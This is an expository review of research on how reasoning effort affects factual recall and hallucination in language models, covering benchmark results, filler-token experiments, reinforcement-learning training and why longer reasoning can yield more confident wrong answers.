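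The flat stretch from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens is also less informative than it looks. A budget only sets an upper limit, and Gemini 2.5 Flash often stopped well below it. In a run with a different prompt, its reasoning averaged between 190 and 350 tokens. Accuracy in that run rose until the average reached about 290 tokens, then dropped. Doubling a budget the model seldom uses up adds little reasoning, so it was unlikely to raise accuracy much.

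### How firm the flat curves are

The count of 14 models somewhat overstates the evidence. Five of them, all open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, reasoned for longer only because of forced "Waits", which are weak evidence about longer reasoning. Their accuracy went up and down with no clear trend. The other nine models, including the two Gemini models that improved, had their own effort settings or budgets.

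Small gains would also be hard to detect. With 800 questions, an accuracy of around 40% has a margin of error of about ±3.4 points. Using the same questions at every effort level reduces the noise when comparing levels, but a true gain of 2 points could still go unnoticed. Zhao and colleagues count a model as consistently improving only if it gains more than 2 points across consecutive levels, so one that gained 1.5 points at each of two steps would count as flat. Their results rule out a large gain from longer reasoning in most of these models, but not a small one.

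The instruction to abstain when unsure could also distort the curve, because a change in a model's willingness to answer affects its accuracy even if its recall stays the same. Zhao and colleagues therefore repeated the SimpleQA test on four models with a prompt that only asked for an answer. GPT-5 and o3-mini stayed nearly flat, and Qwen3-8B fluctuated. Results were similar on SimpleQA Verified, where Gemini 2.5 Flash was again the exception. The plateau is therefore unlikely to result from the prompt or from the repetitive questions that Haas and colleagues removed from SimpleQA.

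### AA-Omniscience scores by effort

AA-Omniscience is a more sensitive test because its original version has 6,000 questions, which reduces the margin of error to about 1.2 points. The accuracy figures below come from results Jackson and colleagues had published by March 2026. The last column is calculated from their hallucination rates and leaves out partially correct answers.

| Model | Setting | Accuracy | Questions answered |
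|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | minimal | 28.1% | 90% |
| | low | 37.4% | 85% |
| | medium | 38.9% | 88% |
| | high | 40.7% | 89% |
| GPT-5.2 | off | 29.3% | 72% |
| | medium | 37.7% | 75% |
| | extra high | 43.8% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | low | 47.1% | 92% |
| | high | 55.9% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | off | 45.2% | 87% |
| | maximum | 46.4% | 79% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | low | 15.7% | 82% |
| | high | 21.5% | 93% |

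GPT-5's curve has the same shape as on SimpleQA. Raising effort from minimal to low added about 9 points, and the two further increases added about 3 in total. Those 3 points are more than noise, but each of the two increases is small enough to count as flat under Zhao and colleagues' rule. GPT-5 also answered slightly more questions at high effort than at low, which could account for 2 of the 3 points if the extra answers were right as often as the others.

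GPT-5.2 kept improving, gaining 6 points between medium and extra high effort, but it also answered 13 more questions in every hundred. Half of its answers at medium effort were right, and at that rate the extra answers alone would add 6.5 points. The extra questions were probably harder than average, since the model had declined them at medium effort, so longer reasoning may have helped with some of them. We can't tell from the totals how much of the gain came from better recall and how much from answering more questions.

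Gemini 3 Pro's results are the clearest evidence against a flat curve. From low to high effort, its accuracy rose by almost 9 points and its wrong answers fell from 45% of all questions to 40%. Longer reasoning must have turned some wrong answers into right ones, because only 8% of the questions had neither a right nor a wrong answer at low effort, and getting all of those right would not quite account for the gain.

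We can't tell from these accuracy figures how long Gemini 3 Pro reasoned at each setting. If "low" was short enough to cut off its reasoning, as the smallest budgets did in Gemini 2.5, part of the gain would come from the early, steep part of the curve. Alternatively, a model with more stored facts may have more to recover by reasoning for longer. GPT-OSS-120B fits this explanation, since it gained nearly 6 points from low to high effort, while the smaller GPT-OSS-20B gained 1.4. Claude Opus 4.6 doesn't fit, because it has stored enough to answer 45% of the questions correctly without reasoning but gained only 1.2 points at maximum effort, when it also abstained more often.

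For newer models, the headline results allow comparisons only between neighboring effort settings near the top of the range. Jackson and colleagues list GPT-5.5 at 56% accuracy with high effort and 57% with extra high. Artificial Analysis reports that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 66% at extra high effort and 67% at maximum on the original benchmark, then 67% and 68% on version 1.1. GPT-6 Astra's penalized score was 44 at high effort and 43 at extra high. These models' scores level off by the top of the range, but the comparisons don't show whether they still rise between low and high effort, as Gemini 3 Pro's did.

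Switching to a newer model has often raised accuracy more than increasing reasoning effort. At extra high effort, GPT-5.2 scored 43.8% and GPT-5.5 scored 57%. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) attributes most of GPT-5.5's improvement over GPT-5.4 on this benchmark to greater knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that, at maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra was 4 points more accurate than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5 gained less than that by going from low effort to high.

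### Where the curve flattens

The low-to-high comparisons suggest that a plateau is common but not universal. The gain was close to zero for o4-mini and about 3 points for GPT-5, but nearly 6 for GPT-OSS-120B and 9 for Gemini 3 Pro. Most of these curves are better described as flattening than as flat, because the larger benchmark shows small gains that an 800-question benchmark would be too small to detect.

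Returns also diminish on tests that measure more than recall. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* reports the model's results on the firm's Intelligence Index, a composite of tests in knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. The score rises from 43 at low effort to 52 at medium, 55 at high and 57 at maximum. Going from low to medium added 9 points and took 8 million more output tokens across the whole index, while going from medium to maximum added 5 points and took 36 million more. These gains can't be compared point for point with GPT-5's recall results because the models and scales differ. Still, the composite score rose 14 points between low and maximum effort, a range in which most models gained little on recall.

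On questions about a single fact, accuracy usually starts to level off within the first few hundred tokens of reasoning. GPT-5 had made most of its gain on SimpleQA by an average of 477 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash peaked at about 290 tokens in the run without an instruction to abstain, and GPT-OSS-20B gained 15 points on TriviaQA with about 94 tokens. Exactly where the leveling off starts is uncertain because these experiments have few measurements between zero tokens and the lowest reasoning setting, so GPT-5 might have done just as well with 200 tokens.

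A limit of a few hundred tokens can lower accuracy even when the model's average is below it, because the model reasons for longer on some questions and the limit cuts those attempts off. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 192 tokens on SimpleQA under a 256-token budget, and its accuracy rose by over 6 points with a larger budget.

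## Why a little reasoning helps a model recall what it has stored

Since a little reasoning doubled GPT-5's accuracy on SimpleQA, its weights must already have held much of the information needed for the new answers. To measure how much a model stores but can't state, researchers need separate tests for storage and recall. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) builds both tests from Wikipedia.

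### Two tests for the same fact

WikiProfile, a benchmark by Calderon and colleagues, has 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. One is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. To test whether a model has encoded this fact, Calderon and colleagues give it the article's text up to Paterson's name and ask it to continue. They also try the same text followed by a question about the bassist's name, because a model trained to answer questions may continue the article in some other way. Both versions resemble the task the model practiced in training. The model responds eight times to each version with reasoning off, and the fact counts as encoded if more than half of the responses to either version are correct.

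A fact counts as known only if the model can produce it without the article. Calderon and colleagues test this with four short questions. The answer to two of them is the bassist, and the answer to the other two is the band. Each pair has one question in the article's wording and one in everyday wording. The model must be right more than half the time on all four. They ask the questions with reasoning off and again with reasoning on, at each model's default setting.

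Each fact then falls into one of five profiles. The table shows the percentage of all facts in each profile for eight of the 13 models. The Gemma models have no built-in reasoning mode, so Calderon and colleagues prompted them to reason before answering.

| Model | Recalled directly | Recalled only with reasoning | Encoded but not recalled | Neither encoded nor recalled | Not encoded, but recalled with reasoning |
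|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 6.8 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.0 | 19.2 | 26.9 | 8.4 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 23.1 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.6 | 7.4 | 32.8 | 35.3 | 0.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 | 56.7 | 0.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 85.2 | 0.5 |

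GPT-5 had encoded 95% of the facts and Gemini 3 Pro 98%. Without reasoning, GPT-5 had encoded but could not recall about a third of the facts, and Gemini 3 Pro about a quarter. Reasoning cut these shares to 12% and 11%.

For the models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, and at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded. The second figure is less reliable for the strongest models because they had encoded nearly all the facts. Gemini 3 Pro had only about 40 unencoded facts and recovered about six. GPT-5 mini is a better test because it had about 360. It recovered 19% of those, compared with 52% of the facts it had encoded but could not recall directly.

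Calderon and colleagues conclude that reasoning mostly helps a model find a fact it has stored, rather than deduce it from other facts. They acknowledge that the difference between encoded and unencoded facts doesn't prove this by itself, since a model that never learned a fact may also lack the related facts needed to deduce it. But none of these questions requires a chain of deductions, so finding a stored answer is the simpler explanation.

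On SimpleQA, Gemini 2.5 Flash may have gained accuracy mainly by declining fewer questions. WikiProfile's grading reduces this problem because it counts only answers that were clearly right or wrong, and other responses made up less than 5% of the total. Gemini 2.5 Flash still recalled 19% of the facts with reasoning on but not with it off, so abstention can explain little of that gain. The net gain is somewhat smaller because models also lost a few facts when reasoning was on.

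Another possible explanation is that reasoning makes a model's answers more varied, so that one of the eight is more likely to be right by chance. That would raise the number of questions the model gets right at least once, but not the number it gets right nearly every time. Both numbers rose in most of the models trained to reason. Prompting the three larger Gemma models to reason raised the first number but lowered the second. This may mean that reasoning improves recall only in models trained to reason, but the Gemma models also differ from the others in size and training data.

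### What makes a stored fact hard to recall

The gap between encoding and recall comes partly from how the two are defined. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two tests with about 100 words of help, but it counts as known only if the model passes four tests with no help. Without reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 83% of its encoded facts on the two questions in the article's direction, but passed all four tests for only about 65%. So about half of the facts that the table counts as GPT-5's recall failures without reasoning are ones it could state in one direction.

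Models' difficulty recalling facts in the other direction is called the reversal curse. According to Calderon and colleagues, Berglund and colleagues showed in 2024 that a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often can't name A when given B. One common explanation is that models are trained only to predict later words from earlier ones. An article that names the band before the bassist trains the model to produce "Bobby Paterson" after "Love and Money", but not the reverse. Without reasoning, 12 of the 13 models did worse on the reversed questions. GPT-5 recalled 74% of its encoded facts in that direction, 9 percentage points less than in the article's direction. Changes in wording had no detectable effect in any model.

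When the models could choose from four possible answers, reversed questions were easier than direct ones for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues take this to mean that a model has learned the association in both directions but fails to produce it in one. But a model could also pick the right option using only the forward direction. If "Love and Money" is one of the options, the model can recall that band's bassist and match him to the question.

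A model could use the same method when it reasons. If it can't recall Paterson's band directly, it can list some Scottish bands of the 1980s and check the bassist of each. This would explain why reasoning helped GPT-5 more on reversed questions (19 points) than on direct ones (12 points), which narrowed the gap between them from 9 points to 2.

Rare facts show a similar pattern. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it could directly recall 63% of the rare ones and 85% of the popular ones. Reasoning added 20 points for rare facts and 11 for popular ones. Page views are only a rough guide to how often the training text stated a fact, but the result adds to the link Smith and colleagues found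 between rarity and failure. In a large model, a rare fact is often stored in the weights, but too weakly for the model to recall it without reasoning.

Small models are missing more of the rare facts. As Gemma 3 grows from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, the share of facts that it neither encodes nor recalls falls from 85% to 23%, while the share it encodes but fails to recall rises from 13% to 32%. Calderon and colleagues conclude that making a model larger improves its storage more than its recall. That is a fair description of the remaining errors, but it understates the improvement in recall. The 1-billion-parameter model could directly recall only 6% of the facts it had encoded, and this figure rises to 24%, 37% and 47% in the three larger models.

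The 95% and 98% figures apply to the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, which other websites often repeat. The encoding test also supplies clues, so a model may sometimes complete the passage by guessing, although Calderon and colleagues tried to remove guessable facts. Models could have stored a far smaller share of the facts behind the professional questions in AA-Omniscience or the obscure details in SimpleQA, and nobody has run the encoding test on those.

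### A hundred attempts at each question

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, approached the same question by sampling. They drew up to 100 answers to each test question from Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, both with reasoning switched on and with it off. They used the 1,000 questions in SimpleQA Verified and another 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which fills templates such as "Who is the author of [X]?" From EntityQuestions they took only four relations (author, spouse, record label and manufacturer), because the answers are hard to guess.

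Their measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. If *c* of *n* samples are correct, the standard estimate for one question is

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the chance that a random choice of *k* samples contains no correct one. For a question that a model gets right in 2 of 100 samples, pass@1 is 2%, pass@10 is 19% and pass@50 is 75%. Averaging over all the questions gives a curve that rises with *k*, and pass@1 is ordinary accuracy.

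The shape of the pass@*k* curve helps distinguish two ways in which reasoning could raise accuracy. Suppose reasoning lifts the chance of a correct answer from 10% to 50% per sample. Ordinary accuracy rises sharply, but pass@100 is almost exactly 100% either way, because even a 10% chance per sample makes at least one correct answer in 100 attempts nearly certain. If reasoning instead lifts the chance from 0.01% to 5%, ordinary accuracy rises by only about 5 percentage points, but pass@100 goes from 1% to 99%. The curves with and without reasoning would therefore meet as *k* grows if reasoning mostly helped with answers that were already fairly likely, and stay apart if it also brought out answers that almost never appeared before.

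The pass@k scores with and without reasoning stayed apart for all three models on both sets of questions, and the gap often widened. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA Verified, reasoning nearly doubled pass@k at some values of *k*. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that reasoning lets a model reach stored answers that it otherwise could not reach in practice. That qualification matters because an answer that does not appear in 100 samples might still appear in 10,000.

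A higher pass@100 could also come from more varied guessing, particularly when the answer is a year, because 100 guesses cover most of the likely ones. Guessing is a less convincing explanation when the answer is an author or a spouse, because there are so many possible names. Calderon and colleagues also found that models trained to reason became more consistently right, which counts against guessing. Pass@100 measures whether a model can produce the right answer at least once in 100 attempts, but a user sees only one answer and can't tell which of the 100 to trust.

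The gain also doesn't seem to come from the minority of SimpleQA Verified questions that take several steps. Gekhman and colleagues separated the 97 questions labeled as multi-step or as needing reasoning from the other 903, and found no sign that reasoning helped more with the 97. The margin of error is wide because that group is so small, but reasoning clearly helped with the 903 simpler questions.

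### Filler in place of reasoning

Reasoning gives a model more computation before it answers and adds new words to its context. Gekhman and colleagues separated these effects in experiments on Gemini 2.5 Flash. First, they let the model reason about a question, replaced its reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, and had it answer with this filler in its context.

Filler text with no information about the question produced most of the gain in ordinary accuracy that came with real reasoning. On SimpleQA Verified, the model scored 20.6% with reasoning off, 26.2% with filler and 27.9% with its real reasoning. On EntityQuestions, it scored 45.7%, 55.4% and 56.9%. The scores with real reasoning are from slightly smaller sets of questions.

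Gekhman and colleagues also ran the model with a single "Let me think." in the reasoning section, to check whether it simply works better in the mode that developers trained most heavily, whatever that section contains. The longer filler did consistently better, so its length must matter. For example, they asked when the National Inventors Hall of Fame inducted Mary Engle Pennington. With reasoning off, the model answered 2019. With its real reasoning, it gave the correct year, 2018, even though that reasoning did little more than restate the question and plan a web search the model could not run. It also answered 2018 after the long filler, but not after the single phrase.

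On SimpleQA Verified, adding filler improved results until the input reached 2,048 tokens, but results got steadily worse at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384. The measure is an average over the whole pass@k curve that gives more weight to large *k*, so 2,048 tokens isn't necessarily the best length for a single answer. Filler did not do as well as real reasoning on this measure at any length.

Researchers found no benefit from filler in older models, but filler now helps models from several developers. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) tested two open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, with dots, counting or the alphabet between the question and the answer. When DeepSeek V3 had to add a number to a fact, such as 93 to the age at which Mozart died, filler raised its accuracy from 54% to about 72%. The benefit again faded when the filler became very long. A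 large Qwen model gained a little on a spelling task and nothing on addition.

Brauer and colleagues also converted the models' internal vectors at the filler positions into the tokens they matched most closely, and found the facts the question called for. When a question asked for the sum of two facts, the first fact appeared early in the filler, the second later, and the sum just before the answer. To check that the model was using this information, they copied the internal state at the filler positions from one question into another. The first question's answer then typically rose from 96th to 11th among the model's candidate answers to the second. When the model got a sum wrong, both facts were usually still present, but the sum was missing. So some of the benefit in these tasks comes from better arithmetic rather than better recall.

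These findings suggest that empty text can help by giving the model more positions at which to process the question. A question of 20 tokens provides 20 such positions. Each filler token after the question adds another, where the model can attend to the question again, retrieve something relevant and store it for use at the answer position. Filler before the question gave no benefit in these tasks, as expected, because those positions can't attend to later tokens.

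Filler tokens let a model do more computation in parallel, but not more steps in sequence. A result from the last layer can return to the first only if the model writes it as a token and reads it back. Filler tokens can't carry a result back because they are the same whatever the model has computed. When a model reasons in writing, it can write a name, which then goes through every layer again and can call up whatever the model associates with it.

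### Related facts as a cue

For simple questions, the model's reasoning mostly listed candidate answers, recalled facts about the subject or planned a search. It seldom contained a chain of deductions. Gekhman and colleagues suspected that the related facts themselves helped the model recall the answer, much as thinking of other people from the same place may help a person remember a name.

To test this, they used a second model to extract the facts from Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning. They discarded any that only repeated the question, and any that linked either the correct answer or Gemini's own answer to the question. The remaining list was usually much shorter than the reasoning. They then turned reasoning off and gave Gemini the question and the list. As a control, they replaced the list with a sentence stating that the context held no factual information, repeated until it was as long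 as the list.

The model did considerably better with the facts than with the control text, and the facts recovered most of the pass@k improvement from full reasoning. Results improved further when Gekhman and colleagues instead put the list of facts into the reasoning section with reasoning on. On EntityQuestions, this matched the results of full reasoning with far less text.

When asked for the 10th king of Nepal with reasoning off, the model answered Jitari Malla. With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev. Gekhman and colleagues removed Birendra from the list because his name gave away the answer, then gave the model the first nine kings with reasoning off. It again named Birendra. When given control text of the same length instead, it named the seventh king.

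Few texts describe Birendra as the 10th king, but many probably list Nepal's kings in order. The question "Who was the 10th king?" looks little like such a list, but once the model has written the first nine names in sequence, its text does, and the most likely next word is the tenth name. In their encoding test, Calderon and colleagues use the opening of a Wikipedia article to give the model a context like the one in which it learned the fact. When a model reasons, it writes a rough version of such a context itself.

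A list can still contain hints after the obvious giveaways are removed, for instance by mentioning the answer in another connection. Gekhman and colleagues therefore repeated the test without any fact that mentioned the correct answer. The benefit shrank but remained well above the control. These results are consistent with the information ceiling, because the model produced every fact on the list from its own weights. For the same reason, some of the facts may be false, and a false one can lead the model to a wrong answer.

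In Gekhman and colleagues' experiments, filler alone produced most of the gain in ordinary accuracy, but related facts did more to help the model recall answers it otherwise almost never gave. It is hard to say how much each effect contributes, and this may differ between models, since these experiments were run only on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### Training a model to recall

If a model has trouble finding facts it has stored, training might help it find them. Ma and Hewitt tried this with GPT-OSS-20B, using reinforcement learning on TriviaQA. The model reasoned about each question and answered it several times, and training favored the attempts that scored above the average for that question. The reward depended only on the answer and its format, not on the quality of the reasoning.

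In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) removed the reasoning and trained three smaller models to answer immediately, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They also removed any test question about the same fact as a training question, so the models could not improve by learning the answers during training. The table shows accuracy before and after training. Ma and Hewitt trained only on TriviaQA, while Yang and colleagues trained each model separately for each benchmark.

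| Model | Writes reasoning | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | yes | 60.1% → 70.0% | 30.7% → 34.9% | 3.5% → 4.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | no | 63.5% → 69.9% | 30.2% → 46.4% | 5.4% → 4.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | no | 54.9% → 65.9% | 22.8% → 36.9% | 3.6% → 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | no | 49.4% → 59.9% | 21.4% → 34.1% | 4.2% → 3.9% |

After reinforcement learning, GPT-OSS-20B gained 10 points on TriviaQA, while its average reasoning length grew only from 94 tokens to 107. Ma and Hewitt saw no improvement in the reasoning itself. When asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model reasoned its way to a writer called Abdul Hamid, whereas the trained model immediately wrote Rudyard Kipling. When asked where a dam was, the trained model went through Venezuela, Vietnam and Colombia before correctly choosing Mexico. Fine-tuning the model on its own successful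 reasoning, without reinforcement learning, raised its TriviaQA score only to 63.8%.

The models that wrote no reasoning improved just as much on TriviaQA, and by 13 to 16 points on Natural Questions. Some of that larger gain may come from learning what kind of answer the benchmark accepts, since its questions are real search queries, which are often vague. But models trained on one set of questions also improved on others, except where SimpleQA was involved. Yang and colleagues found that training improved recall more than extra computation with the original weights, whether that was a majority vote over 32 answers or a prompt to reason step by step.

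To see where the new correct answers came from, the researchers asked each untrained model every question 128 times. Among questions it had originally failed, those with 9 to 16 correct answers in 128 had about a 52% chance of being answered correctly after training. Where all 128 answers had been wrong, the chance was still between 6% and 13%. On Natural Questions, the trained models were far ahead on the first attempt, but the untrained ones had nearly caught up by 256 attempts. Training had mostly taken correct answers that the models already gave occasionally and made them the most likely answers.

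In *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether a model can learn the skill of recall separately from the facts. They trained Qwen3-8B on questions about facts that never appeared in a large sample of web text, then tested it on facts that appeared often but that it had failed to state in three attempts. The two sets covered different types of relation. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the test facts from 0% to 10.1%, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same training facts raised it to only 1%. The model must therefore have learned largely how to retrieve facts it had already stored.

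Better instructions can have a similar effect. Zhang and colleagues asked two models to match medical codes with their descriptions. DeepSeek V3, which does not reason before answering by default, got 54% right when answering directly, while DeepSeek R1, which is trained to reason, got 78%. They then told both models to work down through the coding system, from the chapter to the range of codes to the specific procedure. V3 rose to 72% and R1 only to 79%. These were multiple-choice questions about an unusually orderly body of knowledge, where each level leads to the next, unlike facts such as who won an award.

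### Why the benefit runs out early

These experiments explain why the first few hundred tokens of reasoning help, and they suggest why the next few thousand add so little. The weights store a limited number of facts closely related to a simple question. Once the model has written down the ones that help it recall the answer, writing more facts helps little, and the extra computation that more tokens allow also stops helping.

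Long reasoning is often a sign that the model hasn't recalled the answer. Before its extra training, GPT-OSS-20B averaged 41 reasoning tokens on the TriviaQA questions it got right and 174 on those it got wrong. The model recalled easy facts quickly and kept reasoning when facts were hard to recall, so the extra length probably didn't cause most of the errors.

Some of those facts are not stored in the model at all, which is the most likely reason the smaller models made no progress on SimpleQA. Yang and colleagues note that reinforcement learning can't reward a correct answer that never comes up, so training directly on SimpleQA might fail even if the facts were stored. But Ma and Hewitt trained on TriviaQA, where correct answers came up often. Recall also improved on Natural Questions, while the SimpleQA score rose by only 0.6 points, too little to distinguish from chance.

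Other facts are stored in the weights, but the model doesn't produce them when asked. An earlier study, *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025), asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters roughly 1,700 questions and sampled 1,000 answers to each, without reasoning. It also trained a simple classifier to judge from a model's internal state whether a proposed answer was correct. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the true answer above every wrong one, although the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts.

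Reasoning recovers only some facts of this kind. At its default setting, GPT-5 still failed to recall 12% of the WikiProfile facts even though it had encoded them, three times the share it had neither encoded nor recalled. Calderon and colleagues did not vary the length of its reasoning, so a higher setting might have recovered a few more, but the small gains from longer reasoning on other benchmarks make a large recovery unlikely. If the facts a model recalls don't lead to the answer, writing more facts of the same kind doesn't help, even when the answer is stored. Further training might still help the model recall some of these stored answers.

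## Why longer reasoning can produce more confident errors

A model that can't recall a fact may decline the question or guess. The share of all questions it gets wrong therefore depends on how often it answers as well as on how reliable its answers are:

hallucination ratio = share of questions answered × error rate among those answers.

Zhao and colleagues use this identity to explain how a model can make more errors without recalling fewer facts correctly. Suppose a model at low effort answers 50 of 100 questions and gets 30 right and 20 wrong. At high effort, it answers 80 and gets 32 right and 48 wrong.

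| | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 30 | 32 |
| Wrong | 20 | 48 |
| Declined | 50 | 20 |
| Error rate among answers | 40% | 60% |
| F-score | 40% | 36% |
| Right minus wrong | 10 | −16 |

The model gives 30 more answers for a net gain of 2 right ones, so accuracy rises by 2 points while wrong answers more than double. The high setting would rank first on a benchmark that reports only accuracy, but the low setting would do better on the F-score and on any score that subtracts wrong answers from right ones.

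### How errors change with effort

Zhao and colleagues found that four of the OpenAI models they tested hallucinated more on SimpleQA when they reasoned for longer. As each model's reasoning became more than eight times as long, the hallucination ratio rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, over 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for GPT-OSS-20B. With a larger reasoning budget, Gemini 2.5 Flash's share of wrong answers rose by over 5 points, while Claude Sonnet 4's barely changed.

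At high effort, GPT-5 answered 11 or 12 more questions per hundred than at low effort, but got only two or three more right. The share of its answers that were wrong rose from 26% to about 35%.

Most of the new errors at high effort were on questions the model had declined to answer at low effort. Zhao and colleagues looked at the SimpleQA questions that GPT-OSS-20B got wrong at high effort but not at low effort. At low effort, the model had abstained on 95% of these questions and answered the other 5% correctly. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Ma and Hewitt found that the model gets only 3.5% of SimpleQA right. It had almost no right answers to lose, so nearly all its new errors had to come from abstentions. GPT-5 mini is a better test because it got 22% right at low effort, and Zhao and colleagues report the same pattern there.

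The wording of the prompt affected the error rate more than the length of the reasoning did. Qwen3-8B got 30% of SimpleQA wrong when Zhao and colleagues asked it to answer only when sure, and over 90% wrong when they removed that request. Longer reasoning did not consistently reduce errors under either prompt.

Results on AA-Omniscience are more mixed. The figures in the table are calculated from the accuracy and hallucination rates that Jackson and colleagues published, and could be off by about a point.

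| Model | Setting | Wrong answers, share of all questions | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | minimal | 62% | 86% |
| | low | 48% | 76% |
| | medium | 49% | 80% |
| | high | 48% | 81% |
| GPT-5.2 | off | 43% | 60% |
| | medium | 37% | 60% |
| | extra high | 45% | 80% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | low | 45% | 85% |
| | high | 40% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | off | 42% | 76% |
| | maximum | 33% | 61% |
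| GPT-OSS-120B | low | 66% | 79% |
| | high | 72% | 91% |

On AA-Omniscience, GPT-5's wrong answers stayed at about 48% from low to high effort, while on SimpleQA they rose by 9 points. This is probably because at low effort it declined only about 15% of AA-Omniscience questions, compared with 44% of SimpleQA questions, so there were fewer abstentions to turn into errors. GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B gave more wrong answers at their highest settings. Claude Opus 4.6 abstained more often at maximum effort and gave fewer wrong answers.

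Gemini 3 Pro missed fewer questions but guessed on a larger share of those it missed, so its wrong answers fell by 5 points while its hallucination rate rose by 6 points.

### How a guess gathers support

The reasoning of GPT-OSS-20B suggests one cause for why longer reasoning makes some models answer more often, though Zhao and colleagues do not claim to know why this happens. In one example, the model had to recall an honor from AAAI, an association for AI research. At low effort it considered a few possibilities and abstained. At high effort it wrote "maybe in 2005" and mentioned the person's CV and a list of fellows on the association's website, though it could open neither. It eventually wrote "I am fairly sure it's 2005", which was wrong.

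Once "2005" is in the text, the model is more likely to repeat that year and to write statements that fit it, much as listing nine kings of Nepal made the tenth name more likely. In a closed-book test, the model has no outside source to check the guess against.

Gemini 2.5 Flash made a similar error when asked how much bond Jeffrey Epstein had posted at a Florida jail in July 2006. A 256-token budget cut off its reasoning, and it answered "I don't know". With 512 tokens, it confidently gave a wrong amount. The summary of its reasoning included the phrase "It appears I'm getting confirmation", although the model had no search tool.

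Zhao and colleagues compare this to confirmation bias, people's tendency to favor evidence for what they already believe. To look for it more systematically, they located where GPT-OSS-20B's wrong final answer first appeared in its reasoning. On SimpleQA, the answer first appeared 46% of the way through at low effort and 17% at high effort. On FRAMES, the multi-hop benchmark, the figures were 68% and 26%. The wrong answer also recurred more often at high effort.

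These percentages are relative to the length of the reasoning, so a lower one doesn't mean that the model guessed sooner. If its reasoning grew from 100 tokens to 800, the wrong answer would first appear at about token 46 in the short version and token 138 in the long one. The text after the guess grew most, which also gave the guess more chances to recur. The measurements fit the idea that a model uses much of its extra reasoning to support an early guess, but they don't establish that the repetition made the model more confident, and right answers may also appear early and recur.

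Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, describe a related failure they call flaw repetition. A model attempts a question several times, changing the wording but following the same mistaken line of thought. To a reader, these attempts can look like independent checks that agree.

Direct measurements of confidence only partly support this account. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compares how confident models are before and after they answer. On logic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6's calibration error, which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from 0.34 to 0.47 after the model had reasoned. On TriviaQA, confidence changed much less and matched accuracy better. But strong models answer most TriviaQA questions correctly, so it is a poor test of whether confidence in wrong answers grows.

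SimpleQA, a harder test, is one of four benchmarks in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026). As the title indicates, a model's stated confidence predicts whether it will commit to an answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right. If this also holds for confidence expressed during reasoning, "I am fairly sure" mostly predicts that the model won't abstain.

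### False facts in the reasoning

If true related facts help a model recall an answer, false ones might lead it to a wrong answer. Gekhman and colleagues tested this on the 100 samples Gemini 2.5 Flash generated for each question in SimpleQA Verified and EntityQuestions. They had the same model check each fact in the reasoning separately with web search, then discarded samples that stated no facts or whose facts it could not confirm or refute.

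On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of the samples with only true facts ended in a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

Difficult questions could produce this gap on their own, because a model that knows little about a subject tends to get both the related facts and the answer wrong. Gekhman and colleagues therefore compared samples with and without a false fact for the same question. They kept questions with at least ten samples of each kind, and left out those where both kinds were always right or always wrong. They plotted the accuracy of the samples with a false fact against that of the samples without one. The fitted line should have a slope of about 1 if false facts made no difference, but the slopes were 0.84 and 0.86.

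At a slope of 0.84, a question that the model gets right in 50% of the samples with only true facts would be answered correctly in roughly 42% of the others. This gap is much smaller than the pooled one, so question difficulty probably accounts for much of the pooled gap. Some of the remaining gap may be noise, because each point can rest on as few as ten samples, and random error in the horizontal values flattens a fitted line even when there is no real effect.

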